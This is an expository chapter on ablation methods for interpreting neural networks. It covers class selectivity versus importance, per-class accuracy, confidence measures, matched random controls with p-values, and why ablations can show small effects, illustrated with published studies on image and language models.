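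The selectivity measure can also give a low score to an informative unit. Suppose there are ten equally common classes and a unit has an activity of 10 on five of them and 0 on the rest. If we take one of those five as its top class, the other nine average 4.4, so the unit's selectivity is only 0.38. But its activity always rules out half of the classes, which is one bit of information. A unit that is active on a single class scores 1 but provides only 0.47 bits on average, because it is usually silent, which rules out just one class. Morcos and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis with mutual information, which measures how much a unit's activity reveals about the class, and found similar results.

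### Selective units and the overall loss

Morcos and colleagues ablated one unit at a time in trained networks and recorded how much the loss on test images rose. They then checked whether ablating more selective units raised the loss more.

In the network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095, and ablating many of the highly selective units had almost no effect. In the CIFAR-10 network the correlation was −0.428, so ablating more selective feature maps tended to do less damage. In the ImageNet network, ablating highly selective feature maps did no more damage than ablating the others.

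Most of the negative correlation between selectivity and damage from ablation came from the early layers, and in later layers the two were unrelated. Depth could also have contributed to the correlation when the layers were pooled, because in the convolutional networks selectivity increased with depth while damage decreased.

Morcos and colleagues concluded that class selectivity is a poor predictor of a unit's importance and that highly selective units might even harm performance. They warned that methods for understanding networks by studying such units "may be misleading". They also noted that they had measured selectivity for classes, not features, so the result might not apply to a unit that detects beds.

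### Accuracy by class

Zhou and colleagues replied with a study of AlexNet and ResNet18. They trained both networks on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of 1.6 million photographs of 365 kinds of scene. They ablated one unit at a time and measured the drop in accuracy on validation images, first over all classes and then for each class. Places had 200 validation images per class and ImageNet had 50.

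Ablating the bed unit in AlexNet lowered accuracy by 23 points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms, but overall accuracy on Places fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, which would normally count as no effect. Ablating another unit, which responded to waterfalls, lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points and also reduced accuracy on fountains and hot springs. In the AlexNet trained on ImageNet, a unit that responded to signs on a white background mattered most for ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles.

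For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer of the Places network, ablating that unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 percentage points. But no single-unit ablation in the convolutional layers examined lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point.

Zhou and colleagues also reproduced the result of Morcos and colleagues. In the Places network, removing more selective units reduced overall accuracy less but reduced accuracy on the worst-affected class more, so the two studies are compatible. The sum of the absolute values of a unit's weights predicted both effects, which may be why engineers find this sum useful when they remove units to shrink a network.

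Selectivity also helped predict which class a unit's ablation would damage most. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the units of three copies of AlexNet and tested it on the units of two others. From a unit's selectivity for each class, the classifier correctly predicted the most damaged class 38% of the time, compared with about 0.3% for a random guess among 365 classes.

### Why the average barely changes

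When every class has the same number of test images, the drop in overall accuracy is the average of the drops in each class:

overall drop = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₃₆₅) / 365

A 23-point drop on youth hostels lowers overall accuracy by 23/365 = 0.06 points, and the 15-point drop on bedrooms lowers it by another 0.04. The network classified 46 fewer youth hostels and 30 fewer bedrooms correctly, out of 73,000 photographs. Misclassifying every bedroom would lower overall accuracy by at most 0.27 points.

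Gains on other classes can further hide the damage. If the network stops labelling some hotel rooms as bedrooms, its accuracy on hotel rooms goes up. Zhou and colleagues saw small gains in a few classes that had no evident connection to what the unit detected. Meyes and colleagues found that some classes improved even after they ablated 10% or 25% of the filters in a layer of VGG-19, a larger convolutional network.

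The number of classes affects how much information about individual classes is lost in the average. The table compares two hypothetical units, one that matters a lot to one class and one that matters a little to every class.

| Ablated unit | Damage by class | Overall drop, 10 classes | Overall drop, 365 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 23 points on one class | 2.3 points | 0.06 points |
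| Unselective | 3 points on every class | 3.0 points | 3.0 points |

With ten classes, removing the selective unit would still noticeably reduce overall accuracy, so dilution explains the result of Morcos and colleagues better for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, than for handwritten digits or CIFAR-10, which have ten. On those two datasets, removing selective units either did little damage even to their preferred class or did less total damage than removing units that contributed a little to every class. Zhou and colleagues did not test either dataset, so their reply doesn't settle which.

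Loss, which Morcos and colleagues measured instead of accuracy, has the same averaging problem, because the loss over all images also mixes results from the few classes that depend on a unit with those from the hundreds that don't.

### Could the worst class be a matter of chance?

Zhou and colleagues summarise each ablation by the largest drop in accuracy for any class. The largest of many noisy drops tends to be large even when the ablation has no effect, so this measure needs checking against the drops expected from noise alone.

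Suppose ablating a unit has no systematic effect but changes some borderline predictions, turning 2% of all images from right to wrong and another 2% from wrong to right. Overall accuracy stays the same. In ImageNet, with 50 images per class, each class loses one correct answer and gains one on average, but the numbers vary by chance. Among the 1,000 classes, the worst-affected class would typically have a net loss of about five correct answers, or 10 percentage points. In Places, with 365 classes and 200 images per class, the worst-affected class would typically have a net loss of about eight, or 4 points.

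The drops of 23 and 50 points in Places are much too large to be due to chance. A 10-point drop on ImageNet would be less convincing. The most damaged classes were also ones in which the detected object is common, which is further evidence against chance.

The earlier comparison with randomly rotated directions is a further check, because picking the worst of many classes introduces the same chance effects whichever direction the experimenter removes. In both AlexNet and ResNet18, ablating real units caused larger drops in the worst-hit class than ablating rotated directions did.

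Removing more units gives a stronger signal. In the earlier experiment, Zhou and colleagues removed the ten units that mattered most to each class, and accuracy on that class fell by more than 40 points on average. Some classes fell to very low accuracy after 10 to 15 units were removed. However, the researchers appear to have chosen the units and measured the drop in accuracy on the same validation images. If so, part of the drop comes from picking units whose removal happened to hurt accuracy on those images.

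Bau and colleagues avoided this problem by ranking the units on training images and measuring the damage on validation images. The effect was still large. Removing the 20 units that mattered most for ski resorts, instead of the four in the earlier example, reduced accuracy on ski resorts from 81.4% to 53.5%, barely better than guessing. Accuracy across all 365 classes fell from 53.3% to 52.6%.

Misclassifying every ski resort image would lower overall accuracy by at most 0.27 points, so at least 0.4 points of the 0.7-point drop must come from other classes. The 20 units are therefore important for recognizing ski resorts, but other classes use them too. When Bau and colleagues instead kept only these 20 units, accuracy on ski resorts was still 77.7%, while overall accuracy fell to 2.1%.

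Zhou and colleagues measured class accuracy as the percentage of a class's images that the network labelled correctly. Bau and colleagues instead measured how well the network could tell images of a class, such as ski resorts, from all other scenes, with the two groups weighted equally. A network that labelled every photograph "ski resort" would score 100% for that class on Zhou and colleagues' measure but 50% on Bau and colleagues'. Because the latter includes false alarms, it distinguishes between losing evidence for a class and predicting it less often.

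### Training without selective units

Ablation shows whether a finished network uses its selective units. It can't show whether the network had to learn them, because training could have found another solution if those units had not been available. Ari Morcos, the first author of the 2018 study, later worked on an experiment that tests this directly. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, added a term to the training loss:

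loss = ordinary loss − α × average selectivity

A negative α penalizes selective units, so training reduces selectivity, and a positive α has the opposite effect. Leavitt and Morcos trained 20 copies of each network at each value of α and measured accuracy on test images.

| Network and data | Reduction in average selectivity | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 1.6-fold (from 0.35 to 0.22) | +2.0 points (from 51.6% to 53.6%) |
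| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 3-fold (to 0.12) | No significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 2.5-fold | None |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 20-fold | About −2 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 5-fold | −0.5 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 10-fold | About −1 point |

Increasing selectivity reduced ResNet18's accuracy even at the smallest positive value of α tested, and at α = 5 accuracy was only about 25%.

The selectivity penalty could fall without the network changing much if each class-selective direction were spread over several units, so that no single unit looked selective. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching each layer for the weighted combinations of units with the highest possible selectivity. That maximum also fell as the penalty increased, so the selectivity had not simply moved to other directions. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum hardly changed. This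 is plausible because the network has to separate the classes somewhere before the output.

The results show that these networks didn't need highly selective units to classify images well, but a network trained in the ordinary way may still rely on the selective units it has. AlexNet can rely on its bed unit even if a different AlexNet, trained with the penalty, would recognise bedrooms just as well without one. Researchers need the ablation result to explain an existing network, but may care more about the training result when designing a new one.

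Leavitt and Morcos also report overall test accuracy, so their main results, like those of the 2018 study, don't show whether networks with similar averages perform differently on particular classes.

Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, found an important exception in ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Class selectivity rose sharply during the first pass through the data, then fell within a few passes in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last part of the network. A strong penalty on selectivity in the early and middle layers (α = −20) damaged final accuracy if it applied from the start, but had little effect if it began after the first pass. A weaker penalty (α = −1) made little difference even when applied from the start.

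Ranadive and colleagues found that removing units from the early and middle layers of a trained network in order of selectivity did less damage than removing them at random. They suggest that the selective units in these layers are left over from a crude solution the network uses at the beginning of training. In the last part of the network, the selective units mattered more than random ones. Because the researchers measured overall accuracy across 1,000 classes, the comparison provides little evidence about whether individual classes rely on the earlier units.

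### Later work on selectivity and importance

A selective unit may matter only if it is active enough. In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) divided the units in each layer into 16 equal groups according to their selectivity for a class and their average activity. They measured selectivity as a unit's average activity on the class minus its average activity on other classes, without the division that Morcos and colleagues use. They then ablated one group at a time in AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101.

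One study measured how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of classes by probability after a group of units was ablated. In all four networks, removing the group that was both most selective and most active did the most damage. Removing it from one layer of AlexNet pushed the correct class down nearly 300 places for photographs of bookcases, while for juncos, a kind of bird, no group in any layer caused a fall of more than 60. Other highly selective groups often had little effect. Ranking units by selectivity alone mixes these with the important ones, which would weaken the correlation between selectivity and damage.

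Research from 2026 suggests that selectivity is useful for finding units to ablate but can't replace ablation. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) reports ablating 22 neurons in an audio model that respond selectively to both angry and happy speech. Accuracy fell on those two emotions and changed little on the others, while ablating random neurons had smaller, scattered effects. Detecting this pattern required measuring accuracy by class.

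Selecting neurons by their effect rather than their activity can also work. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) compared three ways of choosing 28 neurons, about 0.006% of the total, in a language model. Switching off neurons whose estimated impact was much greater on the target task than on random text reduced performance by 17.8%. Switching off the neurons with the highest average impact, or randomly chosen neurons, made almost no difference.

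A component's activity doesn't always match its effect on the network's output, especially in layers near the output. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) reports that in late layers, the components most active on a class became less like the ones that drive the network to choose that class, and some of the most active components made the network less likely to choose it. *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026) identified 36 neurons that respond selectively to speckle, a grainy kind of image noise, but restoring their activity did not improve the network's reconstruction of the image.

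### Confidence

Accuracy by class still counts each answer as either right or wrong. Log-probability, the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct answer, also changes when the network becomes less sure. For example, suppose the network must choose between "bedroom" and "kitchen", and ablation lowers the probability of the correct answer from 0.95 to 0.55 for one photograph and from 0.51 to 0.49 for another. Only the second answer becomes wrong, but log-probability falls much more for the first.

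| Photograph of a bedroom | Probability of "bedroom", intact | Ablated | Change in accuracy | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.55 | None | −0.49 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.49 | Right to wrong | −0.04 |

The ablation removed far more evidence from the first photograph, but only the second counts towards a drop in accuracy. On ImageNet, many researchers use top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the five most probable. This measure is even coarser, because the right class can fall from first to fifth without affecting the score.

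Log-probability has no lower limit, so a few extreme cases can dominate the average. If one photograph in 100 goes from a probability of 0.90 to 0.0001 and the rest do not change, the average log-probability falls by 0.09. It would fall by the same amount if every photograph went from 0.90 to about 0.82. Accuracy would drop by 1 point in the first case and not at all in the second, so reporting both measures helps to distinguish a few severe errors from a small loss of confidence across all photographs.

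Researchers also use measures based on the logits. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists the correct class's logit, the margin between it and the highest competing logit, the correct class's probability, and the flip rate, which is the share of images whose predicted class changes. A fall in the correct logit can be misleading on its own. In a two-class model, if an ablation lowers the correct logit from 5 to 3 and the other logit from 3 to 1, the margin is still 2 and the correct class's probability is still 0.88. The flip rate includes changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right, so it can be high when overall accuracy stays the same.

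These measures can give very different results. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, ablated a group of attention heads in the language model Pythia 1B and compared the damage with that from ablating five random groups of the same size. On ordinary text, the loss rose by only 1.95 standard deviations more than the average for the random groups. The logit of the correct token fell by 52.5 standard deviations more than the random-group average.

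Xu attributes the limited effect on the loss to self-repair by later parts of the model. Alternatively, the ablation may have lowered the logits of many wrong tokens too, which would leave the probabilities much the same. Measuring the margin would help to separate these explanations. The standard deviations come from only five random groups, so the exact figures are unreliable. Xu recommends reporting the loss, accuracy and correct logit together.

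Even a graded measure can't detect very small effects. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) describes single-neuron ablations in a model with about 250,000 neurons. The typical effect on the loss was 0.000024, but a sham change about the size of the computer's rounding error produced differences of about 0.0001. The effects of ablating 100 neurons separately also did not predict the effect of ablating them together, and in 90% of the groups tested the two had opposite signs. When effects are this small, it is better to ablate larger groups than to rank single neurons.

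### What to report

The experimenter should decide before the ablation which classes ought to depend on the feature. For a bed unit, these might be bedrooms, youth hostels and hotel rooms, while accuracy on airfields and waterfalls should not change. Choosing in advance avoids searching hundreds of classes for the largest drop. If the classes don't match the feature well, the experimenter can instead compare images that contain the feature with images that don't. For example, some bedroom photographs show no bed, and ablating a bed unit should barely reduce accuracy on those.

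A report should give the number of images in each class alongside its drop in accuracy. With 50 images in a class, one prediction changes accuracy by 2 percentage points, so a 5-point difference between two classes means very little. It also helps to plot the change in accuracy for every class, including those that improved, and to count how often the network wrongly predicts a given class after the ablation. The report should still include overall accuracy, because a large drop would suggest that the ablation damaged the network generally.

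Reporting log-probability alongside accuracy is a good default for measuring confidence. Huang shows that log-probability still varies when accuracy is stuck near 0% or 100%. Experimenters who use a logit should also report the margin or the probability, so that a fall in all the logits is not mistaken for a loss of evidence for the correct answer.

Images that the network did not see in training show whether a unit matters for new photographs, not only for remembering old ones. The experimenter also needs images that played no part in choosing the units, the classes or the measure, since any of these choices can be fitted to chance differences. Test images don't meet this second requirement if the experimenter has already used them to find the units whose removal does the most damage. Splitting the test images into two halves, as Huang did with the data for choosing heads, avoids this problem.

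## Comparing with matched random ablations

Removing units usually does some damage, whatever they represent. To judge whether a targeted ablation did more than that, the experimenter also ablates many random sets of similar units, called matched random controls, and counts how many do at least as much damage. These controls provide a comparison for one chosen set, whereas a cumulative random ablation curve describes a whole network.

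### Why a drop needs a comparison

Suppose ablating 100 units chosen as bed detectors lowers accuracy on bedrooms by 10 points. If ablating 100 random units from the same layer typically lowers it by 9 points, the experiment gives almost no evidence that the network relies on bed detectors in particular. If random sets never lower it by more than 1 point, the chosen units matter far more for recognizing bedrooms than other units do.

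Network A is small enough to test every possible control pair. Ablating the two bed units lowers its sum by 4, and none of the other 14 pairs lowers it by more than 3, so a randomly chosen pair has a 1 in 15 probability of lowering it by at least 4. Two other pairs also make the answer wrong, so the probability rises to 3 in 15 if the experimenter records only whether the answer is right. Measuring the drop in the sum therefore distinguishes the bed units from the other pairs more sharply.

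Real networks have too many possible sets to try them all, so the experimenter draws a random sample. If k of B random sets do at least as much damage as the chosen set, the p-value is

p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

With all 14 other pairs in network A as controls, k is 0 for the sum and 2 for the answer, which gives 1/15 and 3/15 again. The added 1 counts the chosen set itself. Without it, p could be 0, which would mean no random set could do as much damage, and a finite sample can't show that.

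The p-value is the probability that a set would rank this high if it were no different from a random one. A tiny effect can have a small p-value if random sets do even less damage, so the experimenter should also report how much damage the tested set and the random sets cause.

### The procedure

1. Choose the ablation method, the performance measure and the number of units to ablate.
2. Split the data at random into a discovery half and a held-out half.
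3. Choose the candidate units using only the discovery half.
4. Ablate the candidates and measure the effect on the held-out half.
5. Draw B random sets of the same size. Replace each candidate with a unit from the same layer that is active about as often and as strongly, and leave the candidates themselves out of the draw.
6. Ablate each random set in the same way, on the same held-out examples.
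7. Count the random sets that do at least as much damage, and calculate p.
8. Measure the effect of each set on a task that should not depend on the feature, subtract it from the effect on the target task, and calculate p again for the difference.

Testing the five heads on the discovery half, where they were chosen, would make the p-value meaningless. No random set of five heads can have a higher average effect there than the five with the largest effects, so p would be as small as possible even if every measured effect were noise.

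Matching by layer is necessary because ablation does more damage in some layers than in others. Matching by activity matters most when many units are usually off, since setting an inactive unit to zero changes nothing. Matching by activity also narrows the question to whether the candidates matter more than other equally active units. If a candidate matters partly because it is so active, matching removes that part of its advantage.

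### The wrong quantity

Huang applied most of these steps to GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of 12 layers. In the target task, copying, the model read four common words, a full stop and the first three words again, and had to produce the fourth. Huang generated 200 such prompts and split them into 100 for discovery and 100 held out before measuring any head. The second task was to add two numbers between 1 and 20.

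The first obstacle was ablating heads correctly, which has to happen before the attention layer combines them. The layer joins the heads' outputs end to end and multiplies the result by a matrix, the output projection. Huang audited an existing program and found that its hook, the code that changes activations while the model runs, zeroed a head-sized share of the numbers after this multiplication.

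A layer with two heads illustrates the distinction. Suppose head 1 outputs 3, head 2 outputs 1, and the projection produces their sum, 4, and their difference, 2.

| Intervention | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 |
| Zero head 1 before the projection | 1 | −1 |
| Zero the first number after the projection | 0 | 2 |

The late intervention deletes head 2's contribution to the first number and leaves head 1's contribution to the second, without ablating either head.

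On the discovery prompts, the effects measured with the faulty hook for the 144 heads had a correlation of only 0.057 with the correct ones. The two methods' lists of the five most important heads had no heads in common. The methods differed by an average of 0.067 nats per head (a nat is the unit of a natural logarithm), more than twice the average effect of a head on this task.

Random controls would probably not have exposed this mistake. The experimenter would have used the same faulty hook on the random sets, and the heads that scored highest on the discovery half could still beat those sets on the held-out half. Huang instead wrote tests to run before the experiment, which check that the hook zeroes only the requested head's numbers and that removing it restores the original output.

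### Accuracy at its limits

GPT-2 small answered 99.5% of the copying prompts correctly and 0.0% of the sums. No ablation can lower its accuracy on the sums, and only one that does serious damage would noticeably lower its accuracy on copying.

Log-probability can change in both cases. On copying, it averaged −0.83, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.44 for the correct word. An ablation that lowers it by 0.4 nats reduces that probability to about 0.29, which can still be the highest of any word. On the sums, it averaged −7.44, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.0006 for the correct answer. Huang used log-probability both to choose the heads and to test them.

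### The candidate heads and their controls

Of the five heads with the largest effects on the discovery half, three were in the first layer, one in the second and one in the last. On the held-out half, ablating one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.412 nats on average. The ranking of all 144 heads was nearly the same on both halves, with a rank correlation of 0.974.

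Huang used two kinds of random control, each with 1,000 sets of five heads. The first kind drew heads at random from all 144, and the second replaced each candidate with a different head from the same layer. Huang also repeated the experiment on DistilGPT2, a smaller model with 72 heads. The ranges in the table contain the middle 90% of the random sets, and all effects are in nats.

| Measure | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
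|---|---|---|
| Copying: five candidates | 0.412 | 0.586 |
| Copying: random heads | 0.029 (−0.033 to 0.113) | 0.080 (−0.026 to 0.231) |
| Copying: random heads, same layers | 0.051 (0.001 to 0.098) | 0.054 (−0.017 to 0.128) |
| Copying minus sums: five candidates | 0.139 | 0.492 |
| Copying minus sums: random heads | 0.011 (−0.130 to 0.163) | 0.023 (−0.159 to 0.222) |

In GPT-2 small, ablating the candidate heads damaged copying eight times as much as ablating random heads from the same layers, and 14 times as much as ablating random heads from anywhere in the model. None of the 1,000 random sets in either control did as much damage as the candidates, so p is 1/1,001, or about 0.001, for each control.

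Huang measured the effect of ablating each head separately, then averaged five of these effects for every candidate or random set, rather than ablating the five heads together. The 1,000 draws took almost no extra compute because the model did not have to run again for each one. But the comparison can't detect heads that compensate for each other's loss, as the two bed units do in network A.

The control heads also did not match the candidate heads in activity. Some of the candidates may be heads with unusually large outputs, and replacing those outputs with zero is unusually disruptive. Huang used only zero ablation and notes that the study lacks a check with mean or resample ablation.

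### Whether the effect was specific to copying

Ablating the candidates also lowered the log-probability of the correct sums by 0.273 nats, about two thirds of the 0.412-nat drop on copying. Of the 1,000 random sets, 77 had a gap between the two tasks at least as large as the candidates' gap of 0.139 nats, so p was 0.078. Huang calls this result suggestive.

Huang then repeated the experiment once with 500 prompts per task, having committed in advance to report the result whatever it was. Ablating the candidate heads again damaged copying more than either control did (p = 0.001). But their gap between the tasks shrank from 0.139 to 0.056 nats, and about 273 of the 1,000 random sets had a gap at least as large (p = 0.274). If the heads had been specific to copying, the larger sample should have made that clearer. In DistilGPT2, however, no random set matched the candidates' gap.

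Huang concludes that ablating these heads in GPT-2 small has a real effect on copying, but without evidence that the effect is specific to copying. Huang's ladder of causal claims treats these as different claims. The sums are also an awkward comparison because even the intact model could not do them. A fall from −7.44 therefore shows that the model's output changed, but not that it lost an ability.

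### Heads for grade-school maths

Bair and colleagues also compared the five maths heads they had found in Llama 3.1 8B with five random heads. Zeroing the maths heads lowered accuracy on grade-school word problems by 40.6 points, while zeroing the random heads lowered it by 6.0 points (± 5.8). Zeroing the random heads had little effect on other tasks, with average drops of no more than 2.8 points.

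The gap of about 35 points is large, and much of it comes from two heads in layers 15 and 16, which together lowered accuracy by 35 points. An independent study of arithmetic in the same model had already identified both heads. This agreement is useful evidence because the random control probably used very few draws. Bair and colleagues generally report averages over three random seeds, and three draws can't give a p-value below 0.25.

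A random draw from the same model could also include heads whose ablation harms several kinds of task. Ablating either of two heads in layer 1 lowered accuracy on maths by about 81 points, averaged over two test sets. It also lowered accuracy on code, by 41 or 63 points, and harmed performance on general language tasks. Bair and colleagues call these universal heads and excluded them from the sets they chose for each task.

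A random set of five of the model's 1,024 heads has about a 1% chance of including at least one of the two universal heads. Three random sets would all miss them 97% of the time, but about ten of 1,000 sets would include at least one. Removing those ten sets would probably do more damage than removing the maths heads, so p would be about 0.01 instead of 0.001. The universal heads would fail a test of specificity, however, because removing them also ruins unrelated tasks. Random sets matched by layer to the two main maths heads would never include the universal heads.

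### Neurons for Python constructs

Random sets can also contain vital units in a model with many more parts. In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) looked for neurons that respond to Python constructs, such as the "for" loop, in OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model trained on code. For each construct, Wilam compared every neuron's activity where the word is part of the construct with its activity where the same word appears elsewhere, such as in a comment. Wilam chose the 5% of neurons with the largest difference, or 7,373 of 147,456.

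Wilam then zeroed these neurons and measured the loss at positions where Python's grammar fixes the next token, which exist for 16 of the constructs. At the end of the main training run, zeroing the chosen neurons raised the loss by a median of 0.40 nats more than the average for 200 random sets of the same size. The increase was larger than that average for 14 of the 16 constructs, which would happen by chance about 0.2% of the time. The largest gap was 5.95 nats, for "try" statements. Near the start of training, the median gap was 0.06 nats, so the neurons acquired most of their function later.

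The damage from ablating the random sets had a long tail because a few of them contained neurons the model can't work without. The standard deviation of the damage kept growing as Wilam drew more sets, so it was not usable as a unit for measuring the effect. Each random set contains 5% of the neurons, so any particular vital neuron is in one set out of 20. If the model fails only when three particular neurons are missing together, about one set in 8,000 contains all three, and a sample of a few hundred sets usually won't include one.

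For individual constructs, Wilam used 320 random sets. Ablating the chosen neurons did more damage than ablating any of these sets for 8 of the 16 constructs, but for only 2 near the start of training. With 320 sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/321, or about 0.003115. One of 16 tests could easily pass a threshold of 0.05 by luck, so Wilam used the Holm correction, which requires the smallest of the 16 p-values to be no more than 0.05/16, or 0.003125. Using 320 sets was just enough to meet this threshold, whereas with 200 no construct could have passed.

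### Autoencoder features for self-correction

Activity matching is most important for a sparse autoencoder, because nearly all of its latents are off at any moment. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) used activity matching to study self-correction in Llama 3.3 70B in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. While the model answered a question, they added a direction for an unrelated topic to its residual stream, which tended to pull the answer off topic. In 3.8% of 4,877 answers, the model explicitly started again and gave a better answer.

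McKenzie and colleagues then found 26 latents whose activity differed depending on whether an answer was paired with its own question or the wrong one. Setting these latents to zero reduced the rate of successful self-correction to 2.8%. They also drew three random control sets of 26 latents that were active about as often and as strongly as the original 26, and repeated the same questions with the same random seeds. Setting the control latents to zero gave a rate of 4.2%, slightly higher than with no ablation.

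The effect is modest, at about 48 fewer self-corrections in nearly 4,900 answers. The drop would be 2.8 standard errors if the answers were independent, but they came from only 38 questions. The result therefore needed checking on new questions, and the researchers used 20 from other subjects. The intact model corrected itself in 5.0% of those answers, and ablation reduced that rate by 30% to 45%.

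However, McKenzie and colleagues measured each latent's usual activity for the matching on answers written without the added direction, but ablated the latents while that direction was present. In answers that ended in self-correction, the candidates were 4.4 times as active in the off-topic part as in answers without self-correction. Zeroing them may therefore have removed more activity than zeroing the random latents did. Matching activity under the same conditions as the ablation would avoid this problem.

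### How random controls mislead

With B random sets, the p-value can't fall below 1/(B + 1), so even a very large effect can't reach 0.05 with fewer than 19 sets. The table also includes Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026). *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* describes ablating parts of three language models, chosen because those parts are more active when a text is more story-like.

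| Study | Random sets | Smallest possible p | What the random sets matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKenzie and colleagues | 3 | 0.25 | Number, frequency and strength of activity |
| Liu and colleagues | 10 | 0.09 | Number |
| Wilam | 320 | 0.003 | Number |
| Huang | 1,000 | 0.001 | Number; in one control, also layer |

Running more random sets takes time on a large model, which probably explains why the studies with the best matching or the largest models use few draws. A few draws can still support a large gap, but they show little about the tail of the random distribution. If one random set in 100 hits a vital unit, ten draws will miss it 90% of the time, and the chosen set will look more unusual than it is.

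When a random set includes a vital unit, the average and standard deviation of the random sets can hide a real effect of the chosen set. Suppose 99 random sets each raise the loss by 0.05 nats and one raises it by 5, while the chosen set raises it by 0.9. The random sets have an average of 0.10 and a standard deviation of about 0.5, so the chosen set is only 1.6 standard deviations above the average. Yet it did more damage than 99 of the 100 random sets, and its p-value is 2/101, or 0.02. The experimenter should therefore compare ranks, plot the damage from every random set, and check whether the most damaging sets share a unit, since that unit may be the vital one.

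Ablating random units does too little damage to be a fair comparison if they are less active than the chosen units. In Llama 3.1 8B, Liu and colleagues ablated 1,211 autoencoder latents, about 0.1% of those available, and compared them with random sets of the same size. They measured the correlation between the rise in loss on each text and how story-like the text was, which was 0.84 for the chosen latents and 0.04 for the random ones. They chose the latents on one collection of texts and tested them on 394 others, so selection doesn't explain the 0.84. But most random latents would be off on any given text, so zeroing them would do little damage and give a correlation near zero. The control therefore can't show whether other active latents would have produced the same pattern.

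Leaving candidates in the pool has the opposite effect, making the random sets look more damaging. Liu and colleagues left the chosen parts in the random draws, as did Huang in the control that used all 144 heads. In Huang's control, about one random set in six contains at least one candidate. Excluding the five candidates would lower the random heads' average effect from 0.029 nats to about 0.015. The mistake made Huang's test slightly too strict, which did not matter with an effect of 0.412, but it could hide a weaker one.

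Random draws are more likely to include the candidates themselves when the pool is small. Three of Huang's candidates came from the 12 heads of the first layer. If the layer-matched control had drawn three heads from all 12, 62% of the draws would have included a candidate. Huang excluded the candidates from this control and drew without replacement, so no head could be drawn twice. That leaves 84 possible trios in the first layer and 11 possible heads in each of the other two layers, or 10,164 sets in total. Each set's effect is an average of effects already measured, so an experimenter could calculate all of them and get an exact p-value.

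## When ablating a feature changes little

If ablating a feature barely changes a network's predictions, the network may not use the feature. But a network that does use it can give the same result. Other units may carry a copy of the feature, later layers may compensate for the loss, the effect may be too small to measure, or the performance measure may already be near its maximum or minimum.

| Why the effect is small | How to check |
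|---|---|
| The measure has no room to move | Look at the intact network's score, then ablate a part that clearly matters and see whether the score changes |
| The effect is below the measurement floor | Compare it with a sham ablation, and repeat the measurement on separate halves of the data |
| Other units carry the same feature | Ablate all the likely carriers together |
| Later layers make up for the loss | Compare what the part adds to the output directly with how much the output changes after the ablation |

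It makes sense to check the measure and the floor first, because those checks take little effort and the other two only work if the experiment can detect an effect.

### A measure with no room to move

GPT-2 small got all of Huang's sums wrong, so ablation could not lower its accuracy. A loss can also fail to change under ablation. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, by Himanshu Mishra, describes how this happens in models that write out their reasoning before answering.

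Ablating an attention head could destroy a model's ability to reason and still barely lower the probability of the final answer if the written reasoning is already in the prompt. That reasoning usually ends by stating the answer, so the model only has to copy it. In four models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, the average loss on the answer tokens was between 0.00009 and 0.0036, which corresponds to a probability of at least 99.6% for the right token.

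Mishra showed that measuring only the loss on the answer makes important heads look unused. In each of the two smaller models, Mishra ranked the 336 heads by how much ablating them raised the loss on the answer, and separately by how much it raised the loss on the reasoning. Mishra then removed the 40 or so lowest-ranked heads under each ranking and tested the models on grade-school maths problems. The two models scored 27.6 and 32.2 points lower when the answer ranking was used to choose the heads than when the reasoning ranking was used. Results for the 7-billion-parameter models varied too much between runs to show whether the same is true of them.

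Taking the reasoning out of the prompt raised the loss on the answer by 1.24 to 1.65, so this version of the measure had plenty of room to change. But it ranked the heads no better. With its ranking, the two smaller models scored 27.6 and 35.9 points lower than with the reasoning ranking. An experimenter therefore needs a measure that can change and that includes the predictions the feature affects.

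### Effects below the measurement floor

Ablating a single neuron in these models typically had a smaller effect than the sham change described earlier, so a ranking of neurons by these effects is mostly noise. To show this, Mishra ranked neurons, or groups of neurons, separately on each half of the data and compared the two rankings.

| Neurons ablated together | Rank correlation between the two halves |
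|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 |
| 3 | −0.37 |
| 30 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.78 |

The rankings agreed well only once groups reached about 100 neurons, and the correlation stayed above 0.8 for larger groups. The effects also rose clearly above the sham change at 100 neurons.

Adding up many small effects doesn't get around the floor. In each of Mishra's 50 groups of 100 neurons, the effects of ablating the neurons one at a time added up to a negative number, which would suggest that the model does better without the group. But ablating the whole group made the model worse in 45 of the 50 cases.

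Mishra concludes that the effects of single neurons cancel instead of adding up. Part of the disagreement may come from how the study estimated those effects. It used attribution patching, a fast gradient-based approximation whose neuron scores had a rank correlation of only 0.65 with true ablation, too low to pass the study's own validation test. The experiment also covered only one family of models doing mathematics, so 100 neurons is not a general threshold. A tiny typical effect also doesn't rule out a few vital neurons, such as those that Qin and colleagues found.

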